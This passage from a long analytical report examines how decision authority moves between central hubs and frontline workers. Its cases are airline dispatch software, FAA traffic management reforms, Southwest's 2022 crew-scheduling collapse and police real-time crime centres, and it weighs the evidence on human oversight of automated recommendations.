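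Dispatchers turned down about two-thirds of the suggestions, so they were not approving everything, but the acceptance rate cannot show whether they rejected the right ones. They may have spotted problems that the software missed, preferred familiar routes, or been too busy to consider a small saving. To tell these explanations apart, the airline would need to compare the outcomes of accepted suggestions with estimates of what the rejected ones would have achieved. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison, or an acceptance rate for any later period.

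A higher acceptance rate today would also be hard to interpret. When dispatchers reject a suggestion, Flyways prompts them for a reason, and the developers use the answers to improve the software, so acceptance could rise simply because the advice got better.

Flyways learns partly from dispatchers' past decisions, so it may learn to make the errors that dispatchers commonly make, which a dispatcher is unlikely to notice. The developers filter some of this data to stop the software from merely copying people, but their aim is to preserve new ideas rather than to keep the software's judgment independent of the dispatcher's.

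Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Airspace Intelligence, told Kwon that Flyways needs no more oversight from the FAA because humans remain in the loop. The FAA does review the routes, which provides another check. But Buckendorf's argument assumes that dispatchers can catch bad advice, and the experiments of the 1990s are a reason to test whether they can.

### Dispatching by exception

Suppliers now sell software that changes which flights a dispatcher looks at. In Aviation Week's *From Reactive to Predictive*, Zoran Savic describes a move from manual weather checks to management by exception, and then to AI that recommends several options. *Stop Letting Repetitive Work Drive Up Your Dispatch Labor Costs*, a marketing piece from the flight-planning supplier Jeppesen, argues that dispatchers should not have to review stable plans. The software would alert them only to a significant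 change, such as a shift in the weather.

This could give dispatchers more time for difficult flights, but it takes away routine ones they might practise on. Alerts can also have the same weakness as the software in Case 3. An alert that depends only on the forecast will not warn anyone about a route that is dangerous because the forecast may be wrong.

Jeppesen also offers a tool that continually checks existing plans for better alternatives and calculates any it finds. It resembles the automatic version in the 1994 experiment but looks for savings across a whole schedule. The cargo airline Kalitta Air has a tool closer to what Layton and colleagues recommended. According to Kalitta Air's *Transforming Flight Planning* (2026), dispatchers can now compare several fully calculated routes, where they previously had to rely on estimates. None of these suppliers' accounts measures how often dispatchers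 catch a poor recommendation.

### No measurements of dispatchers' skill

No published study appears to have measured whether dispatchers become less skilled after using these tools. Researchers have measured changes in pilots' manual flying, but that is a different skill from planning a route. Akhtar, who works as a dispatcher, finds little published evidence even on how dispatchers use AI predictions when they release a flight. Akhtar's warning that the tools could erode the expertise dispatchers need for unusual events is reasonable, but it is not based on measurements.

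The 1994 experiment would be a good starting point for a before-and-after study. An airline could use similar storm cases to test dispatchers' unaided planning before it introduced a new tool and again a year later. It could also plant poor suggestions, like the one in Case 3, in the tool's output and count how many the dispatchers caught and how many of the rest the captains caught.

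## Returning route and delay decisions from air traffic managers to airlines

Airline dispatchers guide pilots from a central hub, but they also answer to the FAA's command centre, which manages traffic flow across the United States together with traffic managers at regional centres. During the 1990s the FAA handed some route and delay decisions to the airlines. *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999), a study sponsored by NASA, examined what happened when control moved without the relevant knowledge. None of the systems studied used modern AI.

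### Directive, permission and exception

Under control by directive, FAA traffic managers told an airline which route a flight would take. They knew where traffic would be heavy but not what each route would cost the airline, and they had no routine way to find out.

In 1992 the FAA introduced control by permission, under which an airline could ask the command centre for a different route. A specialist there checked with the regional traffic managers before approving or refusing the request. One airline made 15,279 requests in a year and the FAA approved 75% of them, saving an estimated 13.4 million pounds of fuel, or nearly 1,200 pounds per approved flight. The FAA kept the final say, but airline staff learned from these discussions which alternative routes were workable at which times of day. However, every request took up staff time on both sides, and airlines found the FAA too cautious.

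The FAA then moved to control by exception in 1995, when it expanded its National Route Program. Within certain limits, an airline could now file the route it wanted. Traffic managers watched for trouble and could suspend the programme in part of the country during severe weather, and controllers could still reroute a flight in the air. To choose a good route, airline dispatchers had to predict congestion, which had mostly been the traffic managers' job.

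### A flight from Dallas to Miami

Smith and colleagues begin with a case where the people in control lacked the weather data they needed. A Boeing 727 was flying from Dallas to Miami while a line of thunderstorms stretched across Florida from Tampa Bay towards Miami. The dispatcher suggested a new route down the east coast, ahead of the storms. The captain agreed, and a controller approved it.

The next controller refused the new route because the east coast was too busy, and sent the plane back to its original route down the west coast. The captain accepted this without telling the dispatcher, who was following about 30 flights and thought the matter was settled. The storms then closed Miami airport. By the time the captain called the dispatcher, the plane was circling south of the storms, and every other airport it could use was stormy or on the far side of them. Because the plane was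 low on fuel, the crew flew through the line of storms and landed in Miami after very heavy turbulence. Nobody was seriously hurt.

Everyone in this case had the necessary skill and authority. The controller knew about the traffic, the dispatcher knew where the storms were heading, and the captain could have consulted the dispatcher before turning back.

One remedy is to show crews the wider weather picture. Smith and colleagues think this would probably have helped, but they warn that crews with their own weather display may call the dispatcher less often, which would weaken the second check. The Delta crew that left Milan had a satellite imagery app and still flew into hail, so putting the data in the cockpit is not enough. Another remedy is software that alerts the dispatcher when a flight's route changes significantly. But dispatchers may come to rely on the alerts, and an alert is hard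 to design for cases where a crew should have changed course but didn't. Smith and colleagues suggest using several remedies together, so that one can catch errors that another misses.

### Free to choose a route, but blind to the traffic

The expanded route programme created a similar mismatch, though this one wasted fuel rather than endangering anyone. Airlines could choose their routes, but traffic managers still had most of the knowledge about congestion. One dispatcher said filing a route was "like shooting ducks in the dark". Another complained that nobody was getting any smarter without feedback.

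Smith and colleagues collected five months of data from a major airline to see whether this affected fuel use. The airline had filed 21,334 flights under the programme, and its computer predicted they would save 17.7 million pounds of fuel in total compared with the FAA's preferred routes. Of the 267 scheduled flights that had operated at least 20 times, 94 (35%) routinely burned more fuel than predicted. For about 20 of them, the extra fuel exceeded the whole predicted saving.

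Chance could account for only about 13 of the 94. But Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the airline's computer may have underestimated fuel use for reasons unrelated to the programme. A fairer test would also have measured how far fuel use on the FAA's routes exceeded predictions.

Flights from Los Angeles to Dallas had the worst results, so four students tracked five daily departures in the summer of 1996. The FAA's preferred route ran south of White Sands, an area of restricted airspace in New Mexico. Airlines often chose a shorter route to the north.

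| Departure time | Flights observed | Flew the FAA's route | Kept the northern route | Filed north, sent south |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7:00 | 41 | 18 | 7 | 16 |
| 7:15 | 42 | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| 7:45 | 36 | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| 8:15 | 41 | 21 | 16 | 4 |
| 11:10 | 29 | 11 | 15 | 3 |

Flights in the first two departure slots reached Dallas during the noon rush. Controllers sent 30 of the 45 that had filed the northern route back to the south, compared with nine of 56 later departures. The airline had expected the rerouted flights to save 2.3% to 4.5% of their fuel, but on average they burned slightly more than if they had filed the FAA's route from the start.

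A traffic manager in Fort Worth explained that eight to ten extra aircraft often took the northern route at noon, so the managers moved five of them south. An airline might have learned this from its regular conversations with the FAA under control by permission, but mistakes could go on for weeks under control by exception. In April 1998, an airline filed the same route 21 times for its morning flight from Chicago to Atlanta. The flights burned an average of 20% more fuel than the basic estimate, and controllers made 43% of them circle before landing.

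These dispatchers rarely found out why a route had failed, so they lacked the feedback that Bainbridge thought operators learn from. Smith and colleagues proposed software that would show airlines where their flights repeatedly had problems and let them discuss the problems with traffic managers afterwards. The same bottlenecks kept recurring, so the two sides didn't need to talk during every flight.

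Better knowledge would not have solved the whole problem. If the 7:00 flights that kept the northern route saved the expected 3.5%, filing that route saved about 0.8% on average, counting the flights that were rerouted. So a dispatcher who knew about the noon rush might still have filed north and hoped that controllers would reroute a competitor's flight instead.

### Sharing out arrival slots

Smith and colleagues argue that airlines sometimes need a neutral referee when they compete for the same airspace or runway. If snow leaves an airport with one runway and planes take off first-come, first-served, every airline hurries to de-ice its planes and join the queue. The queue becomes so long that some planes need de-icing again, at a cost of $1,200 to $1,500 each.

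Air traffic managers can leave many of the choices to the airlines. When bad weather reduces the number of planes an airport can land, the FAA delays flights on the ground before they leave for that airport. It used to decide which flights to hold. Under collaborative decision making, it now sets the total number of arrival slots and divides them among the airlines. *Improving System Performance Through Collaborative Decision Making (CDM)* (Ball, 2001) explains that the shares follow the published schedule. Each airline then chooses which of its flights will use its slots, so it can protect the flights that would be most costly to delay.

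A further step, called compression, fills slots that would otherwise go unused. Suppose Airline A cancels a flight that had the 4:00 slot, and its next flight, which has the 4:40 slot, can't arrive before 4:15. Airline B has a flight in the 4:20 slot that could arrive at 4:00. The software moves B's flight up to 4:00 and gives A the 4:20 slot in exchange. Both flights arrive 20 minutes earlier, and the 4:40 slot opens up for another flight. Because A gains an earlier slot, it has a reason to report its cancellation promptly, unlike the subordinates in Aghion and Tirole's model who do better by withholding information.

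*Assessing the Benefits of Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management* (Ball, Hoffman and colleagues, 2000) found that compression cut planned ground delays by an average of 12.7% between January 1998 and July 1999, or about 3.2 million minutes in total. The paper estimates that airlines could have saved roughly half of this by rearranging their own flights, as they already did before the reform, while the other half required exchanges between airlines. According to Ball, the total had passed 14 million minutes by 2001.

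These savings are in planned delay on the ground, and Ball and colleagues caution that more delay in the air might offset some of them. They also tested whether planes arrived at San Francisco closer to the rate the FAA had set, and found a slight improvement that was probably not statistically significant.

The evidence for better information is stronger. Because airlines messaged the command centre directly, it learned of cancellations at San Francisco an average of 48 minutes before scheduled departure. Without those messages, it would have learned of them 29 minutes after scheduled departure, even on cautious assumptions. Data from the centre also made local error correction possible. Airlines began to receive the same data as the FAA's specialists, and in some cases they saw that too many flights were heading for an airport and cut their own schedules, so the FAA no longer had to act.

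NEXTOR's *Collaborative Decision Making* (1998), a presentation from an aviation research centre, describes the reform as a move away from centralised FAA control. This is true of decisions about which flights to delay, but the FAA still decides when to impose delays and how many planes may land.

### Moving a decision back to the centre

In New York, the airlines agreed to give some control back to traffic managers. Evening departures often overloaded a block of high-altitude airspace, and the managers' main remedy was to stop all departures for about 45 minutes. If two to four short flights, to cities such as Buffalo or Detroit, stayed at about 22,000 feet, the rest could keep leaving. But dispatchers couldn't tell in advance which flights would need to stay low.

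Under the new procedure, the traffic manager chooses the flights shortly before departure. Airlines load enough fuel for either altitude and can exempt particular flights beforehand, and pilots must agree to the change. Smith and colleagues report no measured results, but the design addresses a weakness of the old directive system, in which traffic managers did not know what a decision would cost the airline.

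Control moved away from the centre in the route programme and towards it in New York. In both cases, the decision-maker needed information that someone else had. An organisation can move that information with the control, or make sure the two people talk when a decision depends on it. If it does neither, the new decision-maker is likely to repeat mistakes that the previous one knew how to avoid.

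### When should a controller step in?

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed "free flight", in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of each other, while controllers would intervene only when necessary. Someone would then have to decide when to take control back from the pilots. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) notes that losing authority to pilots may affect controllers in much the same way as losing it to automation.

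In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) asked four experienced controllers, a dispatcher and a pilot to work through an emergency under the proposed rules. The group saw a radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft announced a climb, then lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude. It was heading for its home base but might land at the nearest suitable airport instead.

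One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft immediately, which another said would be "a mad scramble". The group considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre, but a busy controller could not take in so many messages. Directing only the nearest aircraft might send them into the path of others still choosing their own routes. A general warning would help little, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?" In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the controllers had formal authority over the traffic but very little real authority.

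Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A controller who steps in early doesn't yet know which aircraft are at risk, so must restrict many on little evidence. Waiting gives the controller more information, but may leave time to direct only a few aircraft in a situation that is already getting worse. Dekker and Woods doubt that experience would remove the dilemma, because if a controller steps in early and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the intervention was necessary.

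Whoever sets the threshold for an automatic alarm faces the same dilemma. A sensitive alarm goes off before anyone can tell whether there is a real problem, and a less sensitive one may not go off until the controller has an emergency to handle. An alarm based on the distance between two planes also doesn't show whether their pilots are already dealing with the problem. Dekker and Woods would rather have software report continuously on how hard it is working to keep the situation under control, so that a person can investigate before it fails.

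The study had one small group discuss still pictures under unfamiliar rules and did not compare them with controllers handling the same failure in the usual way. It therefore cannot show how often trained controllers would fail. But the group had no time limit, so time pressure does not explain why they couldn't agree.

### One picture for the FAA and the airlines

The FAA is now using AI to combine its own data with the airlines' data. In June 2026 it chose Air Space Intelligence, which makes Alaska Airlines' Flyways software, to supply new systems for the command centre (US Department of Transportation, *MODERN SKIES*, 2026). One of them, SMART, predicts congestion and recommends routes and departure times. According to the FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, airlines and the FAA often plan from different data, and the software gives them a shared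 view before flights depart.

The FAA started using SMART over Washington in September. Ryan's (2026) *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reported that by mid-November SMART covered all 22 regional centres that control high-altitude traffic, despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight. According to CAPA's *FAA Administrator*, the head of the FAA said in October that it would give airlines recommendations about their schedules but would not "nationalise" them.

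Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that FAA specialists in Washington check the AI's recommendations before passing them on, and that local controllers can decline them. The system had helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes each. As with Flyways, the time saved does not show whether people decline the right recommendations.

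A shared view should make airlines less likely to keep filing routes that traffic managers know will fail, but it also makes a shared error more likely. On the flight to Miami, the dispatcher was able to suggest a safer route because the dispatcher had a view of the storm that the crew and controllers lacked.

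## The collapse of Southwest Airlines' crew scheduling in December 2022

Southwest Airlines cancelled about 16,700 flights over Christmas 2022. Its executives later said it had enough staff and planes to fly the schedule, but its central hub in Dallas could not match the staff to the planes. Two groups at the hub were planning from different data, as the FAA and the airlines had done before they had a shared view.

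### Two programs, two plans

Southwest's dispatchers handled delays and cancellations with the Baker, a program the airline had written itself. It found new routes for aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. A separate group, the crew schedulers, used General Electric's SkySolver to find pilots and flight attendants for each flight. SkySolver's solutions could contradict the Baker's plan, especially during a disruption, according to *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, the pilots' union's written testimony to the US Senate (Murray, 2023).

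Both programs were optimisation software, which searches for a good plan within fixed rules. Neither was modern AI, although the AI Incident Database lists the case.

Southwest was also unusually vulnerable to this kind of conflict. Its planes mostly fly from city to city in sequence, and its crews generally work three days at a time across the network. If the airline cancels a crew's first flight, later flights in other cities may have nobody to fly them.

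### Day by day

On Tuesday 20 December, managers told the union that Chicago Midway airport might close and that Denver would lose some flights. They expected to have enough time to process the cancellations, and put no extra crew schedulers on standby.

The storm reached Denver on Wednesday night, with heavy snow and a temperature of -8°F. Southwest cancelled almost all its Denver flights until Friday morning, and almost all its Midway flights from midday Thursday through Friday. Denver and Midway were the airline's two largest stations and the home bases of a quarter of its flight crews, according to its chief operating officer's testimony, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023).

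By Thursday, schedulers had rebuilt crews' assignments to allow for the delays. Then the airline began cancelling flights shortly before departure, and the schedulers had to start again. On Friday the Baker produced a recovery plan that did not match the crews available.

Over the weekend, crew schedulers told dispatchers they could not handle any more enquiries. On Sunday afternoon, executives thought the worst was over. But planes waiting for crews were occupying gates that arriving flights needed, so the airline cancelled more flights to prevent gridlock at its airports. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How Southwest Airlines Melted Down* (2022), each new round of cancellations undid the crew plans schedulers had just made.

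On Monday 26 December, Southwest stopped trying to recover while flying a full schedule and cancelled about two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. Murray says the airline cancelled any flight it considered "un-crewed" without making dispatchers check which crews were available, which separated more crews from their planes. That night, Watterson told employees that the technology could not match crews with the available aircraft. Schedulers were matching them with pencil and paper. Normal service resumed on Friday 30 December.

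### Why the crew program could not catch up

SkySolver kept running throughout, but it relied on accurate records of where each crew was. Suppose a pilot is due to fly from Denver to Phoenix in the morning and from Phoenix to Oakland in the afternoon. The airline cancels the morning flight at the last minute, and no scheduler has time to record the change. By the afternoon, the record shows the pilot in Phoenix, although the pilot is still in Denver.

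Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* reports Watterson's explanation that the software was very good at changing future assignments but could not record changes retroactively. Once the morning had passed, a scheduler had to find the pilot and work out a new assignment by hand. Meanwhile, more missed flights put more records out of date.

More than 13,000 of the 16,700 cancellations came between 24 and 29 December, when, according to Travel Weekly, the storm was over. Southwest made many of these deliberately, in a three-day reset that gave the hub time to put crews and planes back in place. Southwest Airlines (2023), in its final summary of the event, puts the holiday peak at about 4,000 departures a day and the reduced schedule at about 1,500, so the reset could account for up to 7,500 cancellations.

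The disruption affected about two million passengers. Southwest flew 517 empty planes to reposition aircraft and crews, many of them on routes where it had just cancelled passenger flights. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers, which airlines call deadheading. Some of this moved pilots to planes that needed them, but one pilot did nothing but deadhead for five days and ended up in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from home base.

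### What people at the airports could not fix

Crews were at the airport with planes and passengers, but they needed an assignment from Dallas to fly. The Wall Street Journal reported waits of eight hours or more on the scheduling phone lines, and Murray told the U.S. Senate that some crews spent 17 hours on the phone. Boarding staff could not get answers either. Milwaukee's airport, which relied on Southwest for about 45% of its service, secured passengers' bags but had almost no information about when flights would resume.

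Even staff inside the hub could not reach the schedulers. Pringle (2023), in *‘Warnings were ignored, poor performance was condoned’*, quotes two messages sent to cockpit computers. One asked the crew to confirm who was operating their own flight. In the other, the sender had no news because staff "aren't allowed to walk over and talk to" the schedulers. Hub staff normally tell crews what they cannot see from the cockpit, but here they were asking crews for the most basic data.

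Murray's most striking claim is that Southwest could not "promote" some deadheading pilots to fly the very flight they were riding on, which would have saved flights from cancellation. The testimony does not give a number, or say exactly what prevented it in each case. There are several possible limits:

- **Legal:** federal rules limit pilots' hours and require rest between duties, so someone who had waited all day might no longer be able to fly. The union estimates that more than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours at some point during the collapse.
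- **Contractual:** neither side's written testimony blames the pilots' contract. Murray does say that Southwest at first used reserve pilots before overtime volunteers to save money, but describes this as the company's choice.
- **Technical:** the airline could not reassign crews through SkySolver without current records, and its schedulers could not update them fast enough.

The technical limit probably mattered most, since Watterson said in his message that aircraft were available but the technology could not match crews to them. It could also delay pilots who were well within their legal limit on hours, because the airline still had to confirm that they were. An anonymous poster in *Christmas Meltdown* (2022), a thread on a pilots' forum, complained that the computers "couldn't legalize any crew fast enough". That is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the other accounts.

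Murray also says that very few cancelled flights lacked an assigned captain and first officer. But the same testimony describes crew lists that were wrong, so the recorded assignments do not prove that two rested pilots were at the gate.

Some frontline workers repaired the schedule themselves. Murray told senators that many employees were able to "cobble together a crew, cobble together an airplane" and get passengers moving, and that "they did that on their own". His testimony is evidence that some local error correction survived, but there is no count of these flights, and he did not name the airports or say whether anyone in Dallas approved them.

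Improvising also had risks. A crew at a gate could not see whether another city needed the plane more urgently, or who would fly its next leg. If they left without telling the schedulers, they would make the central record less accurate. Southwest might have avoided most of these problems with a narrower permission that let a deadheading pilot with enough legal hours left take over the flight, provided the crew reported the change.

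### Neglected technology or an exceptional storm?

The union and the company agree on much of the sequence of events but disagree about which part of it was the main cause. Murray blames poor preparation for the storm, outdated crew scheduling and managers who ignored warnings. The union had been raising the problem since 2014. On a podcast on 7 November 2022, Murray said he feared that the airline was "one thunderstorm" away from a complete meltdown.

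Watterson told the Senate "we messed up", but called winter operations the root cause and crew scheduling the "last domino". Denver and Midway did not have enough de-icing equipment, and extreme cold affected jet bridges and the fuel in ground vehicles. By his account, the weather problem had become a crew scheduling problem by 24 December. He acknowledged that other airlines had handled the same weather.

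The storm explains why the disruption started better than why it lasted so long. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida set off a similar failure that led to more than 2,200 cancellations and cost $75 million. The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023) notes that crews were in short supply that time, so the comparison is imperfect. In 2022, Southwest had enough crews but couldn't use them.

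Company managers had also known about the weakness. The Air Current quotes the head of crew scheduling telling employees during the collapse that "we have been long aware of the limitations of our current tools". *Southwest Airlines meltdown highlights insular management team* (Schlangenstein, 2023) reports that the airline acknowledged it had prioritised other improvements over updates to the crew system, despite years of complaints from pilots and flight attendants. The union has its own reasons to criticise management, but management largely agreed with it on this point.

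Other airlines used SkySolver through the same storm without collapsing. Murray takes this as proof that Southwest's own practices were at fault, including its patchwork of separate systems. That is plausible, but the other airlines may never have built up such a backlog. General Electric later made a fix for them as well as for Southwest, which suggests that the gap was in the standard product and that only Southwest had enough late cancellations to expose it.

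No regulator has resolved the argument. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) imposed a $140 million penalty for poor customer service, late flight notifications and slow refunds, but made no finding on the crew software. The department also investigated whether Southwest had scheduled more flights than it could realistically operate, but closed that inquiry without deciding. Southwest disputed the violations and settled.

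The company's review, which drew on an assessment by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, gave three root causes: weak winter operations, waves of late cancellations that forced staff into slow manual work, and poor communication between teams. This explanation is closer to the union's account than the "last domino" explanation was, but the review says much less than the union did about the ignored warnings.

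### Authority and overload

Nobody measured skills before or after the collapse, but there is no sign that deskilling caused it. Pilots could still fly, and the improvised departures suggest that airport staff still knew how to organize a flight. The schedulers are harder to judge because, like Bainbridge's operators, they had to take over by hand when the software failed. Watterson described an excessive workload, telling The Wall Street Journal that there was "not enough time in the day" for the manual solutions, and Southwest called in former schedulers to help with the phones.

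Simultaneous requests overloaded the hub, and frontline workers lacked the authority to act without it. Either problem alone would have done less damage, since a working hub would have given crews their assignments within minutes, and crews with more authority could have saved some flights while the phones were jammed. The overload did not give crews the extra influence that Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, because most of them could not get through to the hub.

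Neither side's testimony shows that Southwest crews had ever been free to assign themselves to flights. The case is therefore evidence of what happens when workers lack that authority, but it doesn't show that they lost it because of new software.

### What Southwest changed

Watterson told senators on 9 February 2023 that a fix to the crew software, designed to help schedulers work through a backlog of broken assignments, would go live the next day. Southwest also trained a reserve group of employees to help crew scheduling in extreme weather, expanded electronic messaging with crews, and set clearer criteria for escalation when late cancellations start to build up. The airline put network planning and the operations centre under one senior leader, and bought more de-icing trucks and engine covers.

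Southwest has since spent $112.4 million on the operations centre, including on software to help aircraft and crews recover from disruptions. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) credited this spending against the last $11 million in cash that Southwest owed on its penalty. Southwest ranked third among the ten largest US airlines for both punctuality and completed flights in the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth and eighth in 2022.

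The department believes the investment produced these results, and it may well have helped. But the 2022 rankings include the collapse, which makes the later improvement in ordinary operations look larger. Good averages are also weak evidence of how the hub would cope with another extreme week. Southwest cancelled only about 70 of 26,000 flights over Thanksgiving in 2022, a month before the collapse. Murray asked Congress to press for full-scale simulations that included frontline workers, and a successful one would be more convincing than a ranking as evidence that the hub could handle such a week.

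Most of the changes make the hub faster or less likely to fall behind. No change in the airline's published action plan lets a crew at the gate take a flight when they cannot reach a scheduler.

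## Police real-time crime centres and the work of patrol officers

In a real-time crime centre, police staff watch live data from across a city or district and pass on what they find to officers. A patrol officer can usually answer a call even if the centre has nothing to add, whereas a Southwest crew could not leave the gate without an assignment from the hub. The idea originated in New York City in 2005. CJTTEC's *Real-Time Crime Centers*, a technology brief for American police, cites estimates of more than 150 and more than 300 agencies with a centre, depending on what counts as one.

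### What a centre does during a call

Staff usually learn of an incident from the dispatch system, and some listen to emergency calls live instead of waiting for the dispatcher's summary. They point nearby cameras at the scene, check whether licence plate readers have recorded a suspect's car, and search police records for the address and the people involved. Some centres also fly drones.

The centre in Tallahassee, Florida, serves the city police, the county sheriff and a university police department. Stults, Brancale and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Violence and Gun Crime in Tallahassee and Leon County, Florida*, describe analysts telling officers on their way to a call which vehicle to look for, or whether the police have recently dealt with someone at the address. One officer explained that knowing a suspect carried guns illegally affected where to park and take cover. Officers decide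 what to do with the information, so the centre is mainly an advising hub. Its analysts recorded 15,692 assists in 2025, or about 43 a day.

Analysts can also start a case themselves. In February 2026, a Seattle analyst using cameras to check on a reported overdose noticed a man nearby whose clothes matched those of a suspect in an assault two weeks earlier. The analyst alerted patrol officers, who confirmed the information and arrested the man within an hour, according to the Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026).

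Software now does some of the monitoring. Plate readers identify wanted vehicles, and acoustic sensors locate gunfire and can open a dispatch record. Some centres also use modern AI in the form of facial recognition and video analysis. CJTTEC notes that plate and gunshot alerts can go straight to patrol officers, which saves time but means that no analyst at the centre has checked them for mistakes. People still put most of the information together. PERF's *Real-time crime centers are transforming policing* (2026), an account of a July 2026 meeting of about 35 American police officials, reports that officers or civilian analysts largely lead operations, while some agencies are beginning to automate parts of the workflow.

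### Less crime in Chicago, more in Baltimore

Chicago began opening centres in individual police districts in 2017. Hollywood, McKay and colleagues evaluated them for the research organisation RAND in *Real-Time Crime Centers in Chicago* (2019). They compared the change in crime after a district got its centre with the change over the same period in districts without one, and estimated reductions of 3% to 17% across ten types of crime. Route Fifty's *How tech helps Chicago keep a lid on crime* (2019) reports expected falls in a district of 14.8% for robbery, 12.9% for burglary and 4.1% for battery.

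This design removes any trend that affected the whole city, but it does not fully account for how Chicago chose its districts. Murders rose about 60% in 2016, and the University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Strategic Decision Support Centers* describes the centres starting in six of the most violent districts. Crime that has just reached an unusual peak tends to fall back whatever the police do. The Crime Lab, which helped set up the centres, credits them with a 21% fall in shooting victims within three months, but some of that fall might have happened anyway.

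In *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?*, Arietti (2023) used a similar method to study how many crimes Chicago's police solved. The data covered all 23 districts over seven years, during which 20 got a centre. The centres were associated with relative increases of 5% in the clearance rate for violent crime and 12% in the rate for property crime. With a 12% increase, a district that solved 10% of its property crimes would solve 11.2%. Arietti argues that clearance rates are a better test of a centre than crime levels because they are closer to what the analysts do.

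Baltimore copied Chicago's model in 2018, but its centres were generally associated with more recorded crime, particularly crimes against people and crimes outdoors. In *The relationship between crime information centers and crime*, Lawrence, Peterson and March (2025) studied four district centres using ten years of crime data. They used a synthetic control, a comparison group built from places without a centre to match the earlier crime trends of places with one. Results varied between districts.

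Lawrence and colleagues think the centres probably helped police detect crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported. The increase in recorded outdoor crime fits this explanation because most police cameras point outdoors, but a real increase in street crime would look the same in the records. Homicides would be a useful check because police rarely fail to record them. Until researchers separate the centres' effect on detection from their effect on prevention, a rise in recorded crime doesn't show that a centre failed, and a fall may understate how much crime it prevented.

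### Did Seattle's analysts triple the odds of an arrest?

Seattle opened a city-wide centre in May 2025. The police department analysed 220,000 responses to emergency calls up to the end of February 2026, and announced that help from the centre triples the odds of an arrest. It also said officers were three times more likely to make an arrest, which is a slightly different claim. If officers normally make an arrest in 10% of cases, the odds are 1 to 9. Tripling the odds raises the rate to 25%, while tripling the likelihood raises it to 30%.

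Selection is a much bigger problem. Many emergency calls involve no offender, or one who left hours ago, and analysts have little reason to spend time on these. They are more likely to help when a crime is in progress or a camera is nearby. The example below uses invented numbers for 1,000 calls and assumes that analysts' help makes no difference. Officers arrest someone in 30% of cases if a suspect is still nearby and in 5% if not.

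| | Arrests, suspect nearby | Arrests, no suspect nearby | Arrests, all calls | Arrest rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With an analyst | 36 of 120 | 4 of 80 | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Without an analyst | 24 of 80 | 36 of 720 | 60 of 800 | 7.5% |

The odds of an arrest are 1 to 4 with an analyst and about 1 to 12 without, so analysts who have no effect on arrests appear to triple the odds. Seattle's analysts surely have some effect, as the arrest in February illustrates. But the department's announcement does not describe any adjustment for the type of call, the time of day or the presence of cameras, so readers cannot tell from it how much of the difference is due to the centre. The city has arranged an independent evaluation by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania.

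A study in Miami dealt with part of this problem by comparing 648 violent crimes that the centre helped investigate with matched crimes that it did not. According to Arietti's summary, the assisted cases had 66% higher odds of being solved, though the police took about as long to solve them. Matching can account for the neighbourhood and type of crime, but probably not for everything that made an analyst think a case was worth pursuing. The Miami centre had the resources to help with only 3% of violent crimes, so analysts could have chosen the more promising ones.

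The same caution applies to a study in Hartford, Connecticut. According to CJTTEC, the study found that the chance of solving a shooting was 442% higher when the centre located and analysed video of it. Much of that difference may come from having video at all, which detectives could have found more slowly by themselves. A fairer test would use a lottery to choose which calls analysts take when they have more suitable calls than they can handle.

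### Car theft in Tallahassee

Stults and colleagues used 56 months of Tallahassee police records to test whether trends changed after the centre began working in early 2023, rather than comparing assisted calls with unassisted ones. Car thefts had been rising by about 0.9% a month and then fell by about 1.8% a month. The share of stolen cars that police recovered had been shrinking but levelled off. Arrests on outstanding warrants, which had been declining, began to rise.

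One would expect these results if the centre worked, because analysts spend much of their time on licence plates and database searches. Crimes against people, which often arise from private disputes, barely changed. Assaults on officers dropped when the centre opened, but the drop did not clearly last. This pattern is more convincing than a fall in every type of crime, which would suggest a wider trend.

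The main weakness is that the analysis had no comparison county, so anything else that reduced car theft from 2023 onwards would look like an effect of the centre. Stults and colleagues acknowledge this. Their university is also a voting partner in running the centre, which gave them good access but makes them less independent than outside evaluators.

Police leaders seem to know that the evidence is thin. The officials at PERF's July meeting all came from agencies with established centres and had many success stories, but they concluded that it is difficult to rigorously evaluate a centre's impact on crime.

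### District rooms, city-wide rooms and phone apps

Most American police forces with a real-time crime centre have a single centre for the whole city. Lawrence and colleagues argue that a district centre can gather and share information tailored to its own area. An analyst in one of Chicago's district centres might learn which corner a drug market has moved to, while an analyst covering an entire city is less likely to. A city-wide centre can more easily follow a car across district boundaries, although Chicago's centres also share information with each other.

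A district centre can serve more people than another city's central one. Arietti points out that an average Chicago district has about 125,000 residents, more than most American police departments serve. No study has directly compared district centres with central ones. Chicago and Baltimore both used district centres but had opposite results, which suggests that other factors also matter.

Placing a crime centre closer to officers does not necessarily leave them with more discretion. Commanders in Chicago use daily briefings at the district centres to decide how to respond to crime patterns. Drexel LeBow's *Chicago Police Department*, an entry written by the force's head of technical services, describes predictive models that inform daily patrol missions and give officers "focused priorities". Science Codex's *District-level, real-time crime centers can help police cut crime levels* quotes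 the view that command decisions became "much more structured and data-driven". Officers who get their daily missions from a nearby centre have less room for their own judgment than officers who only ask a distant centre for information.

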